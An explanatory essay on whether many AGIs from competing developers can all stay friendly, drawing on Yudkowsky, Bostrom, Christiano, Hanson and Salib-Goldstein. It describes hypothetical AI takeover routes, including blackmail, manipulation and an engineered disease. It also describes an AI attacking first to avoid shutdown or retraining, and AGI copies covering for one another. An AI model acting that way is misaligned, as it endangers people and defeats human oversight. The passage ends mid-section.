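# Keeping every AGI friendly when many developers build them

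## Why there may be several AGIs instead of one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. A single AGI could draft a contract, find the fault in an accounting system and plan a chemistry experiment about as well as professionals do now. Much of the early writing on the dangers of AGI assumed that one project would get there first and that its system would quickly surpass every rival. On that assumption, safety depended on getting a single design right. If capability grows gradually, though, several companies or governments may reach AGI within months of one another, and making one developer's system safe would not make the others safe.

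The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the older word for a safe AGI, *friendly*. A friendly system reliably acts for the good of humanity (most researchers now say "aligned with human values"). It would refuse to design a cheap pesticide that poisoned a region's drinking water. An *obedient* system reliably does what its owner wants, whether or not that is good for everyone else. It might warn its owner about the water, but it would design the pesticide if the owner still wanted it. The *safety cost*, which many researchers call the alignment tax, is the speed, money or capability that a developer gives up to make a system friendly. If a company holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing, the delay is part of the safety cost.

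*Take-off* is the rise from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A slow take-off lasts years. For example, a system might match a good chemist at first and outperform the whole chemical industry six years later. In a fast take-off, the same progress might take less than a month.

A world is *multipolar* when several AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power. This would be the case if three American companies and two Chinese ones each ran an AGI and none could overrule the rest. The opposite is *unipolar*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be an AI or a world government able to enforce its laws on every state. Bostrom thought humanity might need something of the kind to keep competition from eroding what people value.

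### What take-off speed has to do with it

Suppose that capability, on whatever scale, doubles every T days. A developer L days ahead of a rival then has a system 2^(L/T) times as capable. A lead of 90 days is worth very different amounts at different speeds:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 90 days | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| year | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| four months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
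| month | 3 | 8 times |
| week | 13 | about 7,400 times |
| three days | 30 | about 1 billion times |

A developer that reaches AGI three months after the leader has a slightly worse product if capability doubles every year. If capability doubles every three days, the leader's AGI is by then about a billion times more capable, and it hardly matters whether the follower made its own system friendly.

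The same formula gives the number of comparable systems, meaning those at least half as capable as the leader's. To be comparable, a rival's system must be no more than one doubling time behind. If four developers trail the leader by one, three, five and eight months, all five systems are comparable when capability doubles every year, and three are when it doubles every four months. When it doubles every week, the leader has no comparable rival, even though none of the others slowed down or made a mistake.

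This sketch is simplified in two ways. It treats a ratio of capability as a ratio of power, but a system eight times better at research still needs factories, money and permission to do much with its ideas. It also holds the lag fixed while the speed of progress changes. A follower might keep up at almost any pace by copying the leader's work, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets, and a leader whose AI does the research might lengthen the lag.

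Measured doubling times so far are near the top of the table. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates the length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish on their own half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. According to charts on Globaia, a website that tracks AI progress, that length has doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a 90-day lead would have agents that can finish tasks 1.6 times as long as its rival's agents can. Task length is only one measure of progress, and METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The best systems had reached about 17 hours by April 2026.

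### How close the developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient measure for comparing companies. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 on an arbitrary scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, to the end of June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

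Those counts are by model, so they exaggerate how often the leading company changes. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, all made by OpenAI, held the best score in turn between December 2025 and June 2026. Globaia counts by company and shows the record passing from one developer to another 12 times up to mid-November 2026, or about once every three months since GPT-4 lost it.

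OpenAI's long lead was also narrow. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 0.3-point gap is about a week's progress. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

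Individuals could also own AGIs. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*. Once such a model reaches AGI, the number of AGIs depends on how many people have the hardware to run it, and nobody can recall the copies.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long that might take. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and asked how far back they had to go to find a record holder that was not significantly better. The average was four months. Their test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of statistical resamplings. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. Edwards and Emberson add that even these figures may understate the lag, because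 open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed companies do not always release their best work.

Some newer estimates of the lag between open and closed models are longer. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skill, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September, open models were about seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes both results, although it introduces open models as getting closer to the best proprietary ones. Two narrow tests cannot establish a trend, but the lag on the general index has also grown, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

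Other observers rate the open models higher. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that, on a different index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. All of these estimates put the lag between three and seven months, which is short compared with a take-off that lasts years.

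### Whether one developer could still pull away

People did most of the research behind those numbers. If AI systems take it over, each better model helps to build the next one sooner, and the developer with the best model also has the best system for doing research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a system designs its own successor with no human help. A three-month lead might then grow by itself.

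The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to make a model) was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty.

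On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29. If rivals stayed at 15, Anthropic would gain about 14 points on them in a year, a significant lead equal to nearly a year of progress at the old rate.

Public scores might not reveal it, either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released when METR reported. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released a few days later, is a variant of the second model, and that the third stayed in-house. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

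METR's report is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is leaving its rivals behind. METR examined one company, with an index of easily checked tasks that may overstate real improvement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. One of METR's calculations even suggests the opposite. Globaia notes that the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models to the trend. METR suggests that earlier models from other companies may have been better tuned to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been behind in 2025, in which case part of its acceleration was catching up, which narrowed the gap between developers.

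There are signs of the same thing at OpenAI. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI looked at the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which its contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This code is only a small part of OpenAI's work and provides little evidence about research itself, but the increase suggests AI is speeding up work at more than one developer.

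Knowledge of how to build AGI can also spread between developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended redacting the causes of the company's speed-up in AI development because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This worry makes sense only if rivals could use the information. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose six authors all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, thinks China could probably steal the training recipe and follow within a few months.

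The effect of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether the speed-up was a single jump or the start of a loop in which each gain brings the next one sooner. METR's data are consistent with both. According to Globaia's summary of the forecasts, a single jump would produce about two years of progress at the old rate during 2027, and a loop would produce four to five, with a long tail beyond that. If the loop shortened the 129-day doubling time in the same proportion, it would fall to about a month, and a 90-day lead would correspond to a factor of seven to eleven, compared with 1.6 now. That might be enough to dominate some industries, but it is far below a factor of a billion. If the loop kept tightening after 2027, the factor would keep rising toward those lower in the table.

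Several developers reaching AGI within months of one another currently looks more likely than one developer reaching it alone, which raises three questions. The first is how many of the systems must be friendly. Yudkowsky sorted safety plans by whether they need every project to behave well, most of them, or only one. The second is whether competition removes friendliness, as natural selection removes a trait that does an organism more harm than good. The third is whether developers or governments can coordinate well enough to prevent that when each of them is a few months from being overtaken.

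## How many of the AGIs must be friendly: Yudkowsky's three strategies

A safety plan that needs every developer to succeed is much harder to achieve than one that needs a single success. Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) sorts plans by how much cooperation they need. A *unanimous* strategy needs everybody to cooperate, so one defector can wreck it. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A *local* strategy needs only a small group with enough talent, determination and money.

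Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, although people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades to work on them, but he warned that history books focus on the movements that succeeded and omit the far larger number that failed. Local strategies are usually the most practical, since raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. He also applied these categories to technology in general. A small group can speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and halting it usually takes everyone.

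### What each strategy assumes

In Yudkowsky's account, the kind of plan needed depends on what AIs can do to people and to one another. A majoritarian plan makes sense if a friendly majority of AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority, and if the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. He compared this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do damage, but not to the whole world. Few researchers want to build an unfriendly AI, so once somebody knows how to build a friendly one, others can copy the method. Laws could require developers to publish their safety methods, or punish those whose AIs cause damage. These laws would not prevent every mistake, but most AIs might still be friendly.

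In an easier scenario, one friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky thought this might happen if institutions could reliably tell which AIs were friendly and gave those AIs power that people could take back. Here too, the first AI must be unable to cause a catastrophe by itself.

A local plan is much more demanding if the first AI to cross some threshold of ability settles the outcome. If that AI is unfriendly, it can wipe out humanity. If it is friendly, it can prevent hostile AIs from appearing or from harming people. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. The lead need not be long. In one of his examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival and builds molecular machines six hours before the rival can, which gives it enough time to shut down the rival's work. In another, the first AI to take over the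 internet's computers keeps everyone else off them, then slows competing projects through economic dominance, blackmail or manipulation.

A six-hour lead matters very little under the smooth growth described earlier. Even if capability doubles every three days, the leader is only 6% ahead. A threshold can therefore produce one winner where steady doubling would leave two nearly equal competitors. With a threshold, only one project has to succeed, but it must do so on its first attempt, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard.

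In the unanimous case, every AI must be friendly, because a single AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity despite the protection of friendly AIs, and no AI is powerful enough to stop researchers from building more AIs or to solve the problem in some other way.

| Case | What an unfriendly AI can do | What friendly AIs can do | Which AIs must be friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy local | Limited damage | One of them, with human help, can hold off any number of unfriendly AIs | At least one |
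| Majoritarian | Limited damage | A majority can protect people from the rest | Most |
| First mover | Destroy humanity, if it crosses the threshold first | The first across can stop or contain later hostile AIs | The first |
| Unanimous | Destroy humanity despite the friendly AIs | They cannot stop people from building more AIs | All |

Yudkowsky considered the unanimous case unlikely and was glad, because he thought humanity would be doomed in that case. He added that people can't choose which case applies, because whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe is no more up to them than the speed of light.

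That seems too strong. A country that stockpiles vaccines and keeps its power grid off the internet limits what a hostile AI can do to it, even though the laws of physics are the same. Governments might also be able to stop people from building more AIs when no AI could. Yudkowsky expected little from controls on hardware, because computers were everywhere and laptops would eventually match existing supercomputers. The largest models now need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so controls look more feasible for those models than they did in 2006.

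### Planning for the first AI

When Yudkowsky drafted the chapter in August 2006, he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely. The gap between a fool and Einstein looks enormous to people but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and possible superintelligences, so an AI might cross it quickly. Evolution put fairly steady pressure on the human brain, yet what humans could do increased suddenly. An AI can also take over a lot of extra hardware at once.

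His last reason was that self-improvement may have a tipping point. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 more, a chain that starts with one improvement dies out after about 1,700. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the chain can go on indefinitely. The two AIs might look almost identical to their developers until one took off.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted to prepare for the case in which the first AI must be friendly. If no sharp jump came, people could switch to a plan for making most AIs friendly. He thought the opposite mistake would be much worse, since a plan designed for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if a first mover appeared. An AI designed to stay friendly through rapid self-improvement should also stay friendly when it improves slowly.

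The bridge comparison works better for the design of an AI than for the politics. Yudkowsky himself says that a majoritarian plan needs a movement that has spent decades winning allies and defeating opponents. If take-off were slow, a small group that had prepared only for a first mover could have an excellent design but no way to get most other developers to use it. The switch he described may come too late unless someone else has been doing the political work all along.

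Progress so far looks more like the slow case, with several developers close together. That makes a single first mover less likely, but it does not show that a friendly majority would be enough. AI could advance gradually and still reach the unanimous case, in which any one system could do irreparable harm and no other system could stop it, so every one must be friendly.

### The arithmetic of needing every system

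Yudkowsky explained why a unanimous strategy must fail by comparing new AIs to cards turned over by a dealer. Each new AI is another card, and an unfriendly superintelligence is the ace of clubs. If the dealer keeps turning over cards, the ace eventually appears, however many harmless cards come first.

Suppose that each system is friendly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all N are friendly is then 0.95^N. This is 0.60 for ten systems, falls below 0.5 at 14, and is 0.08 for 50. For a 95% chance that all 50 are friendly, each system's failure rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in a thousand.

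The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each system fails independently. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar training methods, so one undiscovered flaw could affect all their systems. If the systems all succeed or fail together, the probability that all are friendly stays at 0.95, whether there are ten or 50. If there is an even chance that they share one fate and an even chance that each is independent, the probability for ten systems is 0.77. Cross-company tests offer some evidence on which of these cases is closer to the truth. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so a thousand copies are closer to one system than to a thousand.

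Developers might also get better at making systems friendly. If the first system has a 5% chance of being unfriendly and the chance halves with each new system, the probability that all of them are friendly levels off at about 90%. Failure is certain in the long run only if the risk per system stays constant or falls too slowly. For example, if the second system has half the first system's risk, the third has a third of it, and so on, failure is still certain eventually, but it takes more than half a million systems for the probability that all are friendly to fall below 50%. Yudkowsky left room for improvement of this kind by assuming that no AI finds some other creative solution. A friendly AI could provide such a solution by teaching developers how to reduce the risk quickly enough.

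The method would help only with developers who wanted to use it. It would not improve the odds that an open-weight model stays friendly after somebody deliberately removes its safeguards.

Yudkowsky raised the same objection to AIs designed to stop increasing their abilities at a fixed point. Unless these limited AIs can defeat unlimited ones, or prevent anyone from building them, they make no difference to the outcome. Development continues until someone builds a superintelligence, whether friendly or unfriendly. A developer that stops at a safe level of capability protects its customers from its own system, but everyone remains exposed to systems built by other companies.

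### If only one AGI in ten is friendly

A thought experiment called the polarity problem starts from a much lower success rate and asks whether one AGI or many would be safer. Suppose that only 10% of AGIs turn out friendly. A world with a single, all-powerful AGI then has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a world with many AGIs, some are almost bound to be friendly, but most are almost bound not to be. With ten independent systems, the chances are:

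| What a good outcome requires | If each is friendly with probability 0.95 | If each is friendly with probability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten friendly | almost 1 | 0.65 |
| Six or more of ten friendly | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| All ten friendly | 0.60 | one in 10 billion |

If each AGI has a 10% chance of being friendly, having ten AGIs instead of one raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 65% when one friendly system is enough. If most of them must be friendly, having ten lowers the chance to about one in 7,000. People who agree on how hard it is to make an AGI friendly can still disagree about whether more AGIs would be safer, because they disagree about what one friendly AGI could do.

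Shared flaws change these figures too. If all ten systems succeed or fail together, every number in the right-hand column becomes 0.10, which is far better when all of them must be friendly and much worse when one is enough. Variety among developers therefore helps if one good system can rescue everyone, but it is dangerous if one bad system can ruin everything.

The 10% rate is an assumption, and no measurement supports it over 1% or 90%. The calculation also treats every AGI as equally powerful. One friendly AGI may be enough if it belongs to the leading company and the other nine run on rented hardware, but it may not be enough if safety testing has put it a year behind.

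### Whether the others can stop an attack in time

The choice between these cases depends on whether one hostile system can do irreparable harm before the others stop it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested that good people could use more powerful defensive AIs against bad ones. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists two conditions for this to work. Developers must learn to make the defensive AI reliably good, which they cannot yet do. The AI must also keep a strong strategic advantage over every unaligned AI. Safety measures that greatly hold it back would reduce that advantage, as would technology that favours the attacker.

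Yudkowsky thought technology usually favours the attacker. Guns preceded bulletproof vests by centuries, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. There is still no shield against a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation. That threat might not deter an AI that had hidden copies of itself, or that did not mind being destroyed once it had reached its goal.

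Computer attacks are a relatively hopeful example. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect every part of a network. But when a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker can send the repair to millions of machines. The maker's AIs can also search the code before anyone else sees it. Most damage is reversible, since companies can restore lost files from backups and banks can cancel fraudulent payments. If ten AGIs are searching for flaws and one is hostile, the other nine will probably find most of the same flaws and can get them fixed. This is close to the majoritarian case, although attacks on hospitals or power stations can kill people before anyone restores the system.

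An engineered disease would be much harder to contain, because it spreads by itself and nobody can send a repair to every human body. Suppose infections double every four days and a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive. Without other measures, one infection would double 25 times, to more than 30 million. If the vaccine took 40 days, one infection would double ten times, to about a thousand. Friendly AIs could therefore save an enormous number of people by speeding up detection and vaccine design. They would still depend on factories, clinical trials and delivery, and they could not reverse the deaths that had already occurred.

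Protection against irreparable harm also has to be almost perfect. If friendly AIs stop 99% of attacks that could destroy humanity, the chance that at least one has succeeded passes 50% at the 69th attack. A friendly majority with that record would only delay disaster unless it used the time to improve the defences or prevent attacks from being launched.

Yudkowsky thought the unanimous case was unlikely because an AI able to destroy humanity would probably also be able to stop people from building other AIs. But destroying is often easier than controlling. An AI needs to succeed only once to release a disease, but to police every data centre in the world it must keep succeeding against everyone who wants to cheat. There may be a dangerous period in which AIs can destroy humanity but can't stop people from building other AIs.

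A slow take-off would make that stretch longer. Suppose that an AI needs eight times as much capability to police the world as to destroy it, or three doublings. If capability doubles every week, the stretch lasts three weeks and few new AGIs appear. If it doubles every year, the stretch lasts three years, and at five new AGIs a year, 15 would appear. If each had a 0.95 probability of being friendly, the chance that all of them were friendly would be 0.46. These numbers are made up, but the effect does not depend on them. A slow take-off gives people more time to respond, but it also exposes them for longer to systems that can destroy the world and cannot yet police it.

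### Copying the other side's methods

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how a friendly majority could keep its position. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagined that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people can use AI as well as the unaligned AI can, they can copy whatever it does to gain influence. For example, if it builds factories, they can build 99 times as many. They should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes be sure of doing at least as well as an opponent by adopting the opponent's strategy.

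Christiano treated this as an assumption and listed ways it could fail. One is that friendly systems may be less capable than unfriendly ones. If the friendly 99% grows by 20% a year and the unfriendly 1% by 30%, the unfriendly AI catches up after about 57 years. That may be long enough to find a remedy, but a larger gap between the growth rates would leave much less time. Another is that a hostile AI can manipulate people, who may have no comparable way to influence the AI.

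People are also at a disadvantage because they want to stay alive and keep their children safe during the contest, while an AI might care only about who controls the world at the end. The AI can threaten to destroy something people value, and they may have nothing to threaten in return that matters as much to it. Simple goals may also be easier to pursue than complicated human ones.

The most serious failures come from attacks on people. A friendly AI can copy a hostile AI's factory, but copying its engineered disease would kill more people without protecting anyone. Christiano's reasoning is therefore strongest when AIs compete by growing, trading and inventing, and weakest when one AI can gain by destroying what the others want to protect. Controlling 99% of the world's resources helps against a biological attack only if those resources can stop it in time.

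### Whether AIs with different goals could live under one law

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people needed AIs to share their values. He and Yudkowsky debated the speed of take-off in 2008, in essays including Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" and Hanson's "Shared AI Wins". Hanson expected progress to spread across many companies and machines, so that no single system could take over. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people may have few skills to offer and find local customs strange, but they can live well if the inhabitants obey the law and respect their property. If robots keep peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, breaking it against one group would put the others at risk.

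On this view, a good outcome requires enough AIs that benefit from a common legal order and are willing to defend it, however many of them are friendly. Ordinary societies already work like this. A shopkeeper does not need to love her customers' children, and most customers would not steal from her even if they disliked her.

But law can exclude people as well as protect them. European settlers in North America respected property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. AIs might do the same if they could easily tell human owners from AI owners and agree to respect only the AIs' property. Hanson's argument is more convincing while people and AIs own companies together, use the same banks and rely on the same courts, because a rule against people would then also harm many AIs. It weakens as AIs develop an economy in which people play no part.

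Courts also punish offenders after the event, which can deter an AI that expects to be caught and has something to lose. But punishment cannot help if the first offence kills everyone. Hanson's approach therefore requires much the same condition as Yudkowsky's majoritarian plan, which is that others can stop a lawbreaker before it does irreparable harm.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein developed a modern version of the idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They describe people and a misaligned AI as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People have reason to switch the AI off or retrain it before it becomes dangerous. The AI has reason to attack first, because it would fail to reach its goals if people did either. Without legal rights, it cannot count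 on people to keep an agreement to leave it alone.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. An AI could then sell its work and spend the proceeds on its own goals. Each side would gain from trade year after year and would lose those gains by attacking. The AI would not have to become friendly, as long as peace was worth more to it than war.

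How long that lasts depends on the AI's chance of winning. Suppose that trade would be worth 30 units to an AI over the period it cares about, seizing everything would be worth 100, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. An AI that cared only about the expected total would not attack as long as its chance of winning was below 30%. If it grew powerful enough to have a 40% chance, the same rights would no longer be enough, and people would have to offer it more than 40 units to prevent an attack. The stronger party may gain more from taking than from trading, even though, as economists often point out, two parties can both gain from trade when one is better at everything.

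Several AIs of similar power could keep the chance of a successful attack low, since those that profited from trade would have reason to resist an attacker. That makes legal rights for AIs more promising in a multipolar world than in a unipolar one. But these rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth, hire people and acquire hardware, which could eventually make an attack easier. Legal rights therefore look best suited to the period when AIs are powerful enough to be worth bargaining with but still need the bargain themselves.

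Bargaining among AIs might protect people even if almost none of the AIs were friendly. *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs* imagines a large group in which one AI is friendly and the rest are indifferent, so they would eliminate people only as a side effect of pursuing other goals. The indifferent AIs could keep most of the universe and leave the friendly one a small part where people could flourish. Their only objection would be to losing the resources, and one galaxy would be more than enough for humanity. A single friendly AI could therefore be sufficient if it were powerful enough to get a place in the negotiations.

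Adding a *false-friendly* AI, which has a distorted version of human-friendly values, could ruin the deal. It might want to keep people safe by shutting them in bunkers, lobotomised and on medical drips. An indifferent AI would not care whether people in the friendly AI's galaxy went climbing, but a false-friendly one would see every climber as a person in danger and object to the galaxy itself. A developer that almost succeeds in making its system friendly may therefore leave the friendly AIs with a more determined opponent than a developer that never tried would.

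## Friendliness as a costly trait: Bostrom's argument from evolution

A friendly majority of AGIs can protect people only as long as it stays a majority, and evolutionary biology gives a reason to doubt that it would. A trait that uses energy or reduces an organism's number of offspring becomes rarer over the generations unless something offsets the loss. Eyes, for example, take a lot of energy to grow. When fish settle in a dark cave, those that put less energy into eyes have more left for breeding, and the population becomes blind within a few thousand years.

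*Selection* is the process by which variants that spread or sell better come to make up more of a population. A variant's *fitness* is how fast it increases compared with its rivals in a given environment, so the same trait can be fit in one place and unfit in another. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, uses the cave fish and the sickle-cell gene as examples. One copy of the gene protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease, so the gene is a net benefit in malarial regions but harmful elsewhere.

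If friendliness makes an AGI slower or more expensive, its future depends on whether anything pays for it.

### What can pay for a costly trait

A peacock's tail is heavy and easy for predators to spot. Only a healthy bird can survive with a large one, so peahens that choose large tails get healthy mates, and the males' extra offspring make up for the tail's burden. Biologists call this costly signalling. A developer could send a similar signal by letting hostile outsiders test its models. The test would carry little risk for a company whose systems are safe but would be ruinous for one with something to hide. The company benefits only if customers or regulators then favour it for passing.

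Evolution can also favor helping relatives. A ground squirrel that gives an alarm call draws a predator's attention to itself but saves relatives that carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that such help can spread when rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Two copies of one AGI have r = 1, the highest possible value, so a tendency to help one's copies could spread easily. People share no code with an AGI, so for them r is zero and kinship does not favor kindness toward them. Kinship might even make AGIs harder to police, if copies cover for one another.

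Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours that are likely to feed them in return. An AGI that kept its promises could similarly benefit because people would keep trading with it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights relies on this kind of reciprocity, which lasts only while people have something the AGI wants.

Punishment encourages cooperation by making those who don't cooperate worse off. For example, soybean plants house bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen, and they cut the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop providing it. Similarly, courts could fine the owner of a harmful AGI, and a cloud company could shut it off, but only if someone noticed the harm and still had the power to act.

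The closest evolutionary counterpart to AI development is breeding by humans. Commercial bananas have no working seeds and would die out in the wild, but they cover millions of hectares because farmers replant them. Developers likewise choose which models to train further and copy, so a costly trait can flourish if they or their customers want it. Breeders select for their own purposes, though, and an owner may care more about obedience than about friendliness. Breeding also stops working once the breeder loses control of reproduction, for instance if AGIs copy themselves. Whether selection acts on AI products in this way is an empirical question.

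### Bostrom's two bad futures

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution and technology can be trusted to keep producing better forms of life because they have done so until now. He thought this record was weak evidence, because even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the others. He also argued that a trend that was reliable in the past could still reverse.

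Both of his bad futures begin with *uploading*, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Uploads can copy themselves and buy in skills. For example, an upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to write its letters, and eventually a module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The economy becomes rich and complex, but possibly no one in it is conscious.

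In the other future, the workers remain conscious, but the successful ones do only dull, repetitive work. Friendship, music, sport and jokes were useful to human ancestors, or at least did them little harm, but they may not help an upload competing with a million copies of a more single-minded one.

Bostrom argued that human populations have not outgrown their economies because human desires are badly adapted to the modern world. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his spare time donating to sperm banks, and hardly any men do. Children also take more than a decade to grow up. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, making the average person richer. An upload (a human mind running on a computer) could produce an adult copy almost at once, and a population of uploads might double in days. Without limits on copying, income would fall until an upload earned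 barely enough to keep running. Settling other planets would not solve the problem, because even expansion at the speed of light would add resources much more slowly than unchecked copying would add uploads.

Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests *eudaemonic*, after the Greek word for a flourishing life. Their rivals are *fitness-maximizers*, which give up anything that does not help them spread.

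Bostrom considered whether the need for display might help eudaemonic agents survive. People who sing or tell jokes well show that they are clever and healthy, and perhaps uploads would need to show off too. He had three doubts. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. Second, uploads may have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's accounts rather than his Rolex, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs on the American Northwest coast competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

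Bostrom points out that an auditor who can inspect a mind makes poetry unnecessary as proof of intelligence. Auditing would affect friendliness differently, because an auditor who could inspect an AGI might reveal whether it was friendly, and buyers can reward that trait only if they can detect it.

### How fast a friendly majority would shrink

A type of agent can lose a competition by running out of resources and going extinct, or by surviving, even in growing numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling. Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from much stronger rivals forever. Even if they could, he thought their falling share would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

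The same distinction applies to AGIs. Suppose that unfriendly systems grow at a rate g and friendly ones at g − s, where s is the yearly cost of being friendly. After t years, the ratio of friendly to unfriendly systems is

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−st).

The common growth rate g cancels out, so a boom in AI does not by itself help or hurt the friendly side. Starting from 99 friendly systems for each unfriendly one:

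| Cost of friendliness, s | Friendly share after 10 years | Years until friendly systems are half | Years until they are 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 98.9% | 460 | 919 |
| 0.05 a year | 98.4% | 92 | 184 |
| 0.20 a year | 93% | 23 | 46 |
| 0.50 a year | 40% | 9 | 18 |

People would have most of a century to find a remedy if s = 0.05, but about as long as it takes to plan and build a nuclear power station if s = 0.5.

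The number of friendly systems can grow enormously even as their share falls. If g is 1 and s is 0.5, friendly systems make up only 1% of the total after 18 years, but there are about 9,800 times as many of them as at the start. People might be doing very well if their safety depended only on those systems looking after them. If it depended on a friendly majority that could stop attacks, they would have lost that majority nine years earlier.

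The formula applies only when friendliness slows growth year after year. Suppose that AI companies grow at g = 1 and one of them delays a model by two months for extra safety tests. The tests might cost the same whether or not its engineers can develop the next model in the meantime, but the effect on growth differs. If they can, the company stays two months behind, and a ratio of 99:1 falls once, to 84:1. If they can't start the next model until the tests are over, a 12-month cycle becomes a 14-month cycle. The company's growth rate then falls to 0.86, s is 0.14, and a friendly majority of 99% is gone in 32 years.

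### Preventing the rivals or changing what pays

Bostrom saw only two ways out: stop fitness-maximizers from arising, or change the environment so that eudaemonic agents are the fitter ones.

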